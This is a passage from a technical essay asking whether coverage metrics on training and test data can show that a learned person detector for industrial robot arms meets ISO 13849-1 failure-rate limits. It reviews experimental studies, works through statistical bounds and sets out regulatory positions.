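Fixes may also fail. A school district tried and failed to help train Waymo's driverless cars to stop for school buses, according to a March 2026 *Wired* report cited in Koopman's later essay. In the forum discussion *What's hard about long tails*, one participant objects that the big technology companies build very complex software by fixing problems as they come up. Another replies that this software is full of bugs and doesn't need to be highly reliable. The objection therefore seems weak for a safety function, where one remaining fault can injure someone.

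### Generalisation and closed halls

Koopman's example assumes that each fix removes only one kind of surprise. But what a network learns from one kind of person can help it detect others that are missing from its training data. SMIRK's network, for example, recognised a construction worker although its training data contained none. If each fix in Koopman's second case also removed nine related kinds of surprise, the distance between surprises would rise only to 1.11 million miles. To double the original distance, each fix would have to remove about 50 kinds.

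Salay and Czarnecki divide unknown cases by whether they are similar enough to known ones for their labels to follow. A developer could then argue that nearly all dangerous cases are either known or similar to known ones. To test whether this similarity also holds for the network, the developer can leave one kind of case out of training, such as crouching workers, and measure what share of them the detector misses. Repeating this for other kinds gives an average miss rate. If that rate is 10% and the missing mass is 1.5%, unseen kinds would add misses in 0.15% of approaches. At ten approaches an hour, that is still 1,500 times the limit for PL b, and kinds that nobody listed may be harder to detect than the ones a developer could leave out.

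A closed site should also have a shorter tail of rare cases. *Challenges of engineering safe and secure highly automated vehicles* (2021) notes that unknown situations are considerably more likely in complex environments such as urban traffic. A hall has the same machines every day and mostly the same staff. Koopman argues that robotaxis need remote human help, but he allows an exception for "highly constrained operational limits". He put a question mark after "heavy tail distribution" on one of his slides, since nobody has measured how many kinds of surprise there are, on roads or in halls.

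This reply is fairly strong for one hall but weaker for a product. A detector sold to 500 factories will encounter the unusual cases in all of them, and each factory may have too few approaches to reveal its own. A hall's rare cases also tend to occur during jams, repairs and rescues, when people are closest to the arm.

Employers can protect workers in many of these cases without having to list each one. If workers must switch off and lock the arm's power supply before they climb into a machine, it doesn't matter whether the detector can recognise them there. Someone rushing in to rescue a colleague may skip that step, so an interlocked gate that cuts the power automatically is safer. A household robot has no such gate, and it probably faces a much wider range of rare situations.

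## Does higher coverage go with fewer missed people?

A developer who spends months filling empty cells expects the detector to miss fewer people as a result. That expectation combines three claims, and any of them could be true without the others:

- **Training.** A network makes fewer errors if its training data have higher coverage.
- **Operation.** A network makes more errors on cases whose combinations of attribute values were absent from its training data.
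- **Testing.** A test set with higher coverage exposes more faults.

The amount of data complicates all three. Adding images can raise coverage, as with the random tests at Bosch, but never lower it. Networks also tend to improve with more training images. If a developer doubles the training set and both coverage and detection improve, detection may have improved just because there were more images. A convincing study therefore compares data sets of equal size, or finds a case where the larger set does worse.

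### Errors on unfamiliar combinations

Lanus, Freeman and colleagues (2021) introduced set-difference coverage, the share of combinations in one data set that are absent from another. Kuhn, Raunak and colleagues describe an example from that work in the undated summary *Measurements to Improve AI/ML Training Data Sets*. Models were trained to decide whether a satellite image contained an aircraft, using two data sets of 21,151 and 10,849 images. A model trained on the larger set lost accuracy on the smaller one, but a model trained on the smaller set did just as well on the larger one. According to the summary, set-difference coverage could have predicted this.

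The amount of data can't explain the result, since the model with more data did worse. But there were only two data sets, and they may have differed in other ways, such as image quality. The summary doesn't give the size of the drop.

Cody and colleagues trained a network on 9,000 upright handwritten digits and tested it on 10,000 digits at each of six angles. Each image had four attributes: the digit, whether it has a closed loop, how much of the image is ink, and a region that a second network assigned based on the image's general appearance. The first two columns of results below compare pairs of attribute values in the training and test sets. The last two give the share of digits that the network misread.

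| Rotation | Pairs in the rotated set that training lacks | Pairs in training that the rotated set lacks | Errors on images with only familiar pairs | Errors on images with a new pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15° | 7% | 4% | 4% | 19% |
| 30° | 5% | 6% | 24% | 49% |
| 45° | 10% | 9% | 51% | 82% |
| 60° | 7% | 15% | 69% | 90% |
| 75° | 7% | 25% | 76% | 91% |
| 90° | 9% | 28% | 79% | 91% |

At every angle, the network made more errors on images with a pair it had not seen in training. The training set was the same throughout, so its size can't explain the difference. This is the best support for the claim about operation, though the images with new pairs may be harder. For example, a "1" thick enough to rank among the inkiest images is unusual, and a network might misread it even after training on a few like it.

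Familiar pairs did little to prevent errors. At 60°, 7,874 of the 10,000 images contained only pairs from the training data, and the network still got 69% of them wrong. So even if a factory developer finds that every pair in the hall also occurs in the training data, they can't conclude that the detector will work there.

The first two columns are also hard to use in a safety argument. A developer would want to know what share of the pairs in the rotated set are missing from the training set, but this share barely rises with the errors. It is 7% both at 15°, where the network misread 5% of all digits, and at 75°, where it misread 80%. The errors do rise with the share of training pairs missing from the rotated set, but a high value there is not in itself a safety problem.

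### The choice of features

In *Metric Learning Improves the Ability of Combinatorial Coverage Metrics to Anticipate Classification Error*, Cody and Freeman (2023) used six public data tables, on subjects such as wine, rice grains and breast cancer, to examine how much the link between coverage and error depends on the choice of features. They trained three simple kinds of classifier on each table, divided the test records into those classified correctly and incorrectly, and measured what share of the training combinations each group lacked. They took a larger difference between the groups to mean that coverage was better at anticipating errors.

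They did this with the original features and with new ones from metric learning, a technique that transforms the features so that records of different classes lie further apart. They tested combinations of two, three and four values on six tables, for a total of 18 comparisons. In ten of them, at least one of three metric-learning methods gave a larger difference than the original features. Five showed no significant change, and the new features did worse in all three comparisons for rice.

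So with the same records and classifiers, coverage can look informative or uninformative depending on the features. But a developer could not easily reproduce the improvement, because the metric-learning methods used the correct classes of all the records, including the test records, and a developer doesn't have the correct classes for future camera images.

Cody and Freeman also do not describe making the two groups they compare equal in size. One kind of classifier got 92% of the 762 records in a rice test set right, which leaves about 700 correct records and 60 wrong ones. Sixty records contain fewer different combinations than 700, so the wrong group would lack more of the training combinations even if the errors were random. This effect grows as classifiers become more accurate, because the wrong group gets smaller. Cody and Freeman found larger differences for more accurate classifiers,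 which they interpret as coverage predicting errors better. Comparing the 60 wrong records with 60 randomly chosen correct ones would have shown how much of the difference was not due to group size.

### Training on better-covered data

Cody and colleagues also compared two networks trained on rotated digits. The first learned from 9,000 images at 15°, and the second from 12,000 images split equally among 0°, 15° and 30°. On 30,000 test images at 30°, 45° and 60°, the first misread about 27% and the second about 15% (calculated from the published groups). Only 232 of the test images had a pair new to the second network, compared with 1,337 for the first.

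The second network's better result may not be due to coverage, because it also had a third more training images. It had also trained at 30°, one of the three test angles. The dataset contained only 10,000 images at each angle, and the test at 30° used 10,000, so the 4,000 training images at that angle appear to have also been in the test.

In another experiment, however, Cody and colleagues took the network trained on upright digits and trained it further on rotated ones. Accuracy did not improve when they used only images with new pairs. Mixing 50 or 100 such images into a random sample gave a worse result than the random sample alone. Choosing images from the general regions where new pairs occurred did help. They suggest that isolated odd cases distort what the network has learned about ordinary ones. They also point out that they measured average accuracy, which could hide an improvement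 on the odd cases.

*Active Learning with Combinatorial Coverage* (Katragadda, Cody and colleagues, 2023) has the fairest comparison, because every method could label the same number of records. The researchers started with a small labelled set from each of six public tables and repeatedly chose 25 or 100 more records to label. One method chose the records with the most combinations still missing from the labelled set. The researchers then trained three kinds of classifier on the chosen records, which makes 18 comparisons with random choice.

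Choosing by coverage alone beat random choice in only five of the 18 comparisons, and no difference was much larger than 4% (calculated from the published scores). Choosing by coverage multiplied by the classifier's uncertainty about each record beat random choice in 14 comparisons, by up to 6.5%, and also beat uncertainty alone in 14. Coverage therefore seems to help, but mainly among records the classifier is already uncertain about. For a person detector, this suggests filming for the empty cells that resemble its known weaknesses before the others.

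Lanus, Lee and colleagues (2025) varied how unevenly combinations occurred in training, in a pilot study with one public data set and several classical learning methods. Greater unevenness sometimes improved performance and sometimes harmed it, and adding more data did not always remove the effect. Standard measures of feature importance did not predict when unevenness would do harm. Evening out the combinations is therefore not a reliable remedy by itself.

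### Tests that aim to find faults

*Towards Defect-based Testing for Safety-critical ML Components* (Sahu and Carlan, 2024) starts from the premise that nobody had shown how measures of data quality help to detect or reduce faults in learned components. Sahu and Carlan propose that developers choose such a measure, add test data until the measure reaches a target, and check whether the component now performs worse, which would mean the new data have exposed a weakness.

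Their first component recognises stop signs. It missed 3.33% of them in the original test set, which had no images labelled as snowy, and 32.6% when artificial snow was added to the images. A value missing from the data did correspond to a serious weakness here, at least with simulated snow.

The second component marks railway tracks in images. Its test set already contained 712 of 714 possible pairs of labels, a coverage of 99.7%, but the only weather labels were sunny, rainy and cloudy. When Sahu and Carlan added artificial fog to the test images, the score for how well the marked areas matched the true ones fell from 57.7% to 43.9%. The coverage figure did not reflect this weakness because fog was not among the labels, so the researchers had to notice the gap themselves.

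Neither result shows that coverage is a good way to choose tests. Random noise, which fills no gap in the list of scenes, lowered the railway score to about 5%. Almost any strong distortion makes a network perform worse, so a useful experiment would compare images that fill a gap with an equal number of new images of conditions already in the set. Sahu and Carlan did not make this comparison. They also did not train either component on the new images, so the study provides some evidence about detecting faults but none about reducing them.

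### Coverage inside the network

Some researchers measure coverage inside the network instead of in the images. A network is made up of many small units, each of which calculates a number for every image. A unit is activated if its number exceeds a threshold, and neuron coverage is the share of units that at least one test image activates. Measuring it requires no attribute model, which makes it tempting for a developer who doubts that the list of attributes is complete.

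A test set can easily reach a high coverage score without testing anything relevant. Suppose one random image in 100 activates a given unit. The chance that a test set activates that unit is 10% with ten images, 63% with 100 and almost 100% with 1,000. A thousand ordinary pictures of upright workers could therefore activate nearly every unit, even if the detector misses everyone who crouches.

Developers can also raise the coverage score with images that no camera would ever record. Sahu and Carlan altered images of stop signs until they had produced every missing pair of unit activations, and the component then missed 98.33% of the signs. This miss rate means little unless such images can occur on a road. Sahu and Carlan acknowledge that developers should check whether artificial cases can occur.

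Guo, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models*, reviewed 89 papers on these methods and 19 studies that tested how well they work. The results for neuron coverage are mostly discouraging:

- Li, Ma and others found no significant correlation between neuron coverage and the share of natural images that a network misclassified. Test sets with high coverage found many errors mainly because they contained images designed to fool the network.
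- Yan and others kept test sets the same size and varied the proportion of such deceptive images. Neuron coverage did not rise with the number of errors. A related measure did, which records how far the network's response to an image differs from its responses to the training data.
- In a separate study, Yan and others added images that raised coverage to the training data, and this did not necessarily make the network more robust.

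The digit experiment by Cody and colleagues does not refute the first finding, although they claim it does. They measured combinations of attributes in the data, while Li, Ma and others measured activity inside the network, so both results can be correct. Guo and colleagues conclude that researchers need measures tied more directly to what a test is meant to find. Neuron coverage can at most show a factory developer that a test set is very uniform, and it should not count as evidence that the detector finds people.

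### What would settle it for people

None of the studies in this section measured how many people a detector misses. They concern aircraft, digits, data tables, stop signs and railway tracks, and the data sets most common in the survey are for classifying whole images. The closest in topic is a 2025 paper on coverage and bias in face-recognition data, but recognising a face is quite different from noticing a worker behind a rack. The paper is listed in *Data Assurance for AI Test and Evaluation*, a research group's publication list.

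A laboratory with a robot cell could test the claims directly:

1. Film many volunteers in all 162 permitted cells, and keep half of the volunteers for testing only.
2. From the other half, draw training sets of 3,000 images with pairwise coverage of 60%, 80% and 100%, ten sets at each level. Use the same number of volunteers in each set, so that variety among people doesn't rise with coverage. Then do the same with 6,000 images.
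3. Train the same detector on each of the 60 sets, and adjust its threshold so that all versions produce equally many false alarms.
4. Count missed approaches by the test volunteers, separately for each cell.

If higher coverage reduces misses among the detectors trained on 3,000 images, coverage helps independently of volume. Comparing these detectors with those trained on 6,000 images shows whether doubling the data reduces misses more than raising coverage does.

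Researchers can use the same detectors to test the claim about operation without the problem of the thick "1". The combination of crouching and dim light is in the training data of only some detectors, so researchers can compare misses on exactly the same approaches. To test the claim about testing, they can draw equally large test sets with different coverage and count how many of a detector's known weak cells each set reveals. They should also calculate coverage with an irrelevant attribute, such as the weekday of the recording, because the attribute model adds nothing if that coverage predicts misses just as well.

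The experiment is practical. If each detector were tested on a separate group of approaches, about 430 per group would give an 80% chance of distinguishing a miss rate of 10% from one of 5%. This is a standard calculation that assumes the approaches are independent. Testing every detector on the same approaches should require fewer.

The effect of higher coverage on misses may well differ between cells. In a dataset of fixed size, every added image of someone lying down replaces one of someone upright, so higher coverage could reduce misses of collapsed workers but increase misses of people walking past. The researchers would then have to weight each cell by its exposure and the harm a miss could cause to tell whether the detector had become safer.

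## Can coverage replace a measured failure rate?

Nobody has yet shown how many fewer people a detector misses when dataset coverage increases. Even if the effect were large, a developer could not directly compare a coverage percentage with the limits in ISO 13849-1, which are in dangerous failures per hour. An argument from coverage alone needs a way to convert a coverage percentage into a failure rate.

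### From cells to failures per hour

Every approach to the robot arm belongs to exactly one cell of the attribute model, if everything the model lacks counts as one extra cell. Let *pᵢ* be the exposure of cell *i*, and *mᵢ* the probability that the detector misses a person who approaches in that cell. The probability that an approach is in cell *i* and ends in a miss is then *pᵢ* × *mᵢ*. Adding these products over all cells gives the probability of a miss for an approach of any kind, so

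dangerous failure rate = approaches per hour × sum of (*pᵢ* × *mᵢ*)

This calculation treats every missed approach as a dangerous failure. If a developer can show that only a fraction of the misses in a cell could injure someone, they may multiply that cell's term by that fraction.

Suppose 95% of workers walk and 5% crouch, and the detector misses 0.1% of those who walk and 10% of those who crouch. At ten approaches an hour, it misses 10 × (0.95 × 0.001 + 0.05 × 0.1) = 0.0595 approaches per hour, or about one every 17 hours. Crouching workers account for 84% of the misses.

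A coverage score does not measure how often a situation occurs or how often the detector fails in it. It shows only which cells have at least one image, so it is the same whether workers crouch once a minute or once a year, and whether the detector finds everybody in the test images or nobody.

In *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021) base their reliability estimate for learned classifiers on the same sum. They distinguish tests that look for faults from tests that assess reliability. Coverage mainly helps find faults, whereas checking the hourly limit requires assessing reliability.

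### What one example per cell proves

If the detector misses people in a cell with probability *m*, it finds all of *n* independently chosen people with probability (1 − *m*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of *m* at which this probability falls to 5%:

upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

| People tested in the cell, none missed | Upper bound on the miss probability | Time to collect at ten approaches an hour |
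|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 6 minutes |
| 10 | 26% | 1 hour |
| 300 | 1% | 30 hours |
| 3 million | One in a million | 34 years |
| 30 million | One in 10 million | 340 years |

The times apply only if every approach falls in this cell, so a rare cell takes far longer. The last two rows correspond to the limits for PL b and PL d at ten approaches an hour.

One example proves almost nothing about a cell, because a detector that misses 19 people in 20 still has a 5% chance of detecting the only person in the test.

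Nine well-chosen images were enough to cover every pair in the robot cell. A detector that misses 10% of people in every cell has a 39% chance of finding the person in all nine images. The developer could then report full pairwise coverage and no misses, even though the detector would miss one approaching person an hour, a million times the PL d limit. Testing one person in each of the 162 cells is better but still far from enough. A detector that misses 1% of people everywhere has a 20% chance of passing that test, even though it would miss someone every ten hours.

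The developer could test 30 people in each cell, 4,860 in all. If the detector finds all of them, pooling the results gives an upper bound of 0.06% on the miss rate, but only if the 4,860 approaches are a random sample from operation or the detector is equally good in every cell. Suppose one cell makes up 40% of all approaches, and the detector misses 9.5% of people there and nobody elsewhere. It would have a 5% chance of passing all 4,860 tests, even though it would miss 3.8% of approaches in operation.

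### How much room unseen cells leave

At ten approaches an hour, PL d allows a miss probability of 10⁻⁷ per approach across all cells. The cells without test data contribute their total exposure times the detector's miss probability in them. That contribution must not exceed 10⁻⁷, even if the detector never misses anyone in the cells with test data.

| Share of approaches in unseen cells | Highest permissible miss probability there |
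|---|---|
| 1.5% | One in 150,000 |
| 0.09% | One in 9,000 |
| 0.01% | One in 1,000 |
| One in a million | One in 10 |
| One in 10 million | No limit |

The two largest shares are the Good-Turing estimates from the earlier example with 10,000 approaches. If 1.5% of approaches fall in unseen cells, the developer has to assume that the network generalizes well enough to miss only one person in 150,000 in those cells. Testing this by leaving known cells out of training would take about 450,000 approaches without a miss, and the left-out cells would have to be at least as difficult as the unseen ones.

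SMIRK's network generalised well to the construction worker, but it still missed him in about one in 1,250 images. That rate is per image rather than per approach, and some of the images were taken from far away, but the gap is large.

A developer who assumes nothing about generalisation has to show that at most one approach in ten million falls in an unseen cell. That would take about 30 million recorded approaches, all in known cells.

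A monitor that stops the arm when an image looks unfamiliar could relax these requirements if it reacts to the images on which the detector fails. In the movement-prediction experiment by Thumm and colleagues, such a monitor removed only two of 436 failed predictions. The test recordings came from the same collection as the training data, so perhaps few of those failures involved anything unfamiliar. But the result shows that a network can fail on inputs that its monitor does not flag as unfamiliar.

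### A good average with a bad cell

Measured rates have a different weakness. Suppose there are only two cells, ordinary workwear and fire protection suits:

| Cell | Exposure | Miss probability | Contribution to the overall miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary workwear | 99.95% | 0.01% | 0.01% |
| Fire protection suit | 0.05% | 100% | 0.05% |

The detector misses everybody in a suit, yet its overall miss rate is only 0.06%. If the developer tests it on 3,000 randomly chosen approaches, there is a 22% chance that none involves a suit, in which case the test would probably show no misses.

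The average is correct as long as exposure stays the same. If a furnace repair raises the share of suits from 0.05% to 5% for a week, the overall miss rate rises to about 5%, more than 80 times the measured rate, even though neither the detector nor the cell has changed.

The average also doesn't show who bears the risk. If only one employee wears the suit, the detector never protects him, while it protects his colleagues very well. An hourly limit for the whole safety function doesn't prevent this.

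If a detector's failure rate were as low as the standard demands, a cell in which it misses everyone could occur only rarely, at most about once in 114 years at PL d and ten approaches an hour. The rates developers can realistically measure, one in 1,000 or one in 10,000, would allow such a cell to occur far more often. A developer who reports one of these rates should therefore also report which cells the sample contained and how many people were in each.

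### The case for statistical evidence

The argument for requiring measurement is that the safety target is a probability, and a developer can't derive a probability from a list of covered conditions. Dong and colleagues accept structured safety cases, but they want the claims in them to be probabilistic and backed by estimates of both factors in the sum.

The method divides the input space into cells so small that everything inside one should have the same correct label. In the simplest example, the inputs are points in a square divided into 250 × 250 cells. The method estimates each cell's exposure from how densely the recorded data lie around it, then tests the classifier on random points within the cell and counts the errors. For images, the method first compresses each one into a few numbers, because dividing up all possible pixel values would produce far too many cells.

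These cells are much smaller than a category such as "crouching in dim light". For images, each cell contains slightly altered versions of one picture, so the method tests whether small disturbances change the result, not whether the detector will find a new crouching worker.

Most cells contain no recorded data, so their correct labels are unknown. Dong and colleagues label them by a vote among the classifier's own predictions, on the assumption that it does better than chance in every cell. This assumption fails in the cases that matter most for a person detector. If the network misses nearly everyone in a silver suit, the vote will label those cells as containing nobody, and the estimate will count the misses as correct answers. They expect future research to relax this assumption. They also acknowledge that the data may not match the distribution met in operation, since developers usually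 balance training data between categories.

Thumm and colleagues show that a developer can calculate an hourly rate of dangerous failures for a learned component and keep it below the PL d limit. For their movement predictor, they report a rate of at most 9.5 × 10⁻⁷ per hour with 99.999% confidence. The evidence is narrower than the confidence level suggests. All the test recordings show one person. The researchers placed the 436 failed predictions at random positions around a simulated robot, 265 billion times in total, and four placements ended in an unsafe contact.

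The predictor has a published failure probability of 1.3% per control cycle. The hourly rate therefore requires a probability of about 8 × 10⁻¹¹ that a failed prediction leads to an unsafe contact (calculated from the published figures). This second probability comes entirely from the simulation. Simulating billions of placements makes it precise for those 436 movements but adds no new postures or people.

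The calculation also assumes that one person is always present. Thumm and colleagues leave the case of people entering or exiting to later work. The calculation therefore bounds errors in predicting where a person will move, but does not give the rate at which the camera system misses people. They call their result necessary but not sufficient for PL d, partly because their system has only one channel and no redundant hardware.

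Measurement becomes more practical if the detector doesn't have to meet the whole target alone. Dong and colleagues divide a system's target among its parts using fault-tree analysis, which traces an accident back to the component failures that could cause it. Suppose a conventional motion detector stops the arm in 99.9% of the approaches that the learned detector misses. The learned detector is then allowed to miss one approach in 10,000 instead of one in ten million. About 30,000 random approaches without a miss would support that figure, and collecting them would take four months at ten an hour.

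The motion detector's 99.9% figure needs its own evidence, and it has to hold for the people the learned detector misses, including those who crouch without moving. About 3,000 approaches by such people would be enough if the motion detector reacted to every one.

### Coverage as part of a larger argument

Kurzidem and colleagues consider relying on measured performance alone infeasible because there are too few test samples. They want developers to add evidence about properties of the network, such as evidence that very slight noise in a clear image adds no more than 0.01% new errors. A safety case of this kind uses coverage alongside measured misses, searches for systematic weaknesses and checks of the monitors that run during operation.

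The table of collection times is the best support for this position. If a direct test takes 340 years, the developer has to use something else or give up. Machinery standards don't require such a test for ordinary software either, and rely on measures against systematic faults.

The comparison with ordinary software is limited, because ordinary software has a specification and engineers have decades of experience with the measures applied to it, while dataset coverage has no such record. There is also no accepted rule for combining the evidence, so nobody can say how much full pairwise coverage and a passed noise test together lower the upper bound on misses. Carmakers have faced the same difficulty since ISO 21448, a standard for hazards that arise without any component breaking, began to require quantitative targets alongside the qualitative argument.

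This approach therefore seems reasonable for deciding whether a detector is ready for a supervised trial. It doesn't justify claiming that the detector meets PL d, or even PL b. The nine-frame calculation shows how easily a developer can wrongly infer the second claim from the first.

### Keeping the detector out of the safety function

Some practitioners reject relying on machine-learned detection for safety at all. *Why AI Should Never Be Responsible for Warehouse Safety*, a July 2026 opinion piece in EHS Today, argues that AI may steer a robot but must not decide whether it stops for a worker. It assigns that decision to a separate safety layer with defined, verifiable logic, which should work even when the AI misreads the scene. EHS Today lists the author, Michael Bearman, as chief legal and safety officer of Vecna Robotics, which sells warehouse robots.

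His strongest point is that separation makes the detector's miss rate irrelevant to the safety claim. If a laser scanner stops the robot for every object, nobody has to estimate how often workers crouch or wear suits. His comparison with chatbots that invent facts is weaker, since a person detector has one narrow task and a tester can count its errors.

One of Bearman's own examples shows that separation has limits, because conventional safety systems can have unlisted cases too. In 2018, a robot in a New Jersey warehouse punctured a can of bear repellent, and 24 workers went to hospital. According to Bearman, the robot did what its designers intended, but its safety system had never accounted for what it was carrying.

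German accident insurers are cautious about AI in machine guarding. Beckers (2025), in *Einsatz von KI im Maschinenschutz*, considers it difficult at present to prove rigorously that such AI is safe, because requirements are missing and tests are very complex. He recommends using AI for assistance functions that make no formal contribution to reducing risk. In the same issue of DGUV Forum (2025), the insurers' chief executive, Stefan Hussy, says that AI can detect people at danger points, but that testing has to come first and still needs much research.

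In *Hochautomatisierte mobile Maschinen*, KAN (a German body that represents occupational safety in standardisation) lists inadequate person detection among the unsolved problems of driverless machines. KAN and the French institute INRS both conclude that technical safeguards must take priority, and KAN seems to count state-of-the-art person detection among these safeguards. In February 2026, DGUV Test, the insurers' testing body, issued *Principles for the testing of Person Detection Systems for Mobile Machinery*.

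Certifiers are more willing to assess learned safety functions. *Type examination of machines that use AI for safety functions*, from the Danish technology institute DTI, uses a working definition of "self-evolving behaviour" that includes networks that stop learning before use, and DTI offers to examine such machines. According to a release on PresseBox, learned safety components need a separate assessment whether or not harmonised standards for AI exist. The testing company TÜV SÜD says its procedures let it certify AI requirements even without such standards. DTI and TÜV SÜD both earn money from these assessments, and their willingness to certify doesn't establish what evidence they should accept.

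Safety depends on whether the detector's output can prevent a stop. Suppose a learned detector slows the arm when it detects someone approaching, and a light curtain still stops the arm whenever anyone enters. If the detector misses a worker, the light curtain stops the arm abruptly and production loses some time. Beckers recommends this kind of assistance function, though workers might come to rely on the early slowing and approach the arm less carefully.

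The arrangement gives up the main reason for using a learned detector, which is to keep the arm working when a vehicle passes. That benefit requires letting the detector prevent a stop, which makes missing a person dangerous again, so a developer who wants it still has to address the failure rate.

### Work that coverage can do

The attribute model still helps in measuring the rate, because it lets the developer place tests where they reduce the uncertainty most. A standard rule from survey statistics makes the number of tests in each cell proportional to *pᵢ* × √(*mᵢ*(1 − *mᵢ*)). In the example with 95% walking and 5% crouching, a third of the tests would be on crouching workers. The developer then weights the results by exposure. This method needs about a third as many approaches as a simple random sample to estimate the overall miss rate with the same precision. It requires rough values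 of *mᵢ* beforehand, which a small pilot test can supply.

The model can also help developers decide where to collect more data, though the emptiest cell isn't always the best choice. Suppose one cell has 5% exposure and 30 passes, and another has 0.1% exposure and one pass. Multiplying exposure by the upper bound on the failure rate gives a possible contribution of 0.48% for the first cell and 0.095% for the second. More tests in the first cell would therefore do more to reduce uncertainty about the overall rate. A developer may still choose the rare cell if a miss there is more likely to kill someone.

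Weights are easier to challenge when written down for each cell. If the developer claims that 5% of workers crouch, a shop steward or maintenance manager can say that the figure is closer to 10%. The calculated miss rate then rises from 0.6% to 1.1% without new tests of the detector. Nobody could correct an overall average this way if the proportions in the test set were unknown.

The developer can use the same calculation to check whether a change in use has made an old result invalid. If suits become more common, they can enter the new exposure to suits and see how far the failure rate has risen. That exposure has to come from a source other than the detector's own log, such as people who check a sample of the video, because a detector that misses everyone in a suit will record nobody wearing one.
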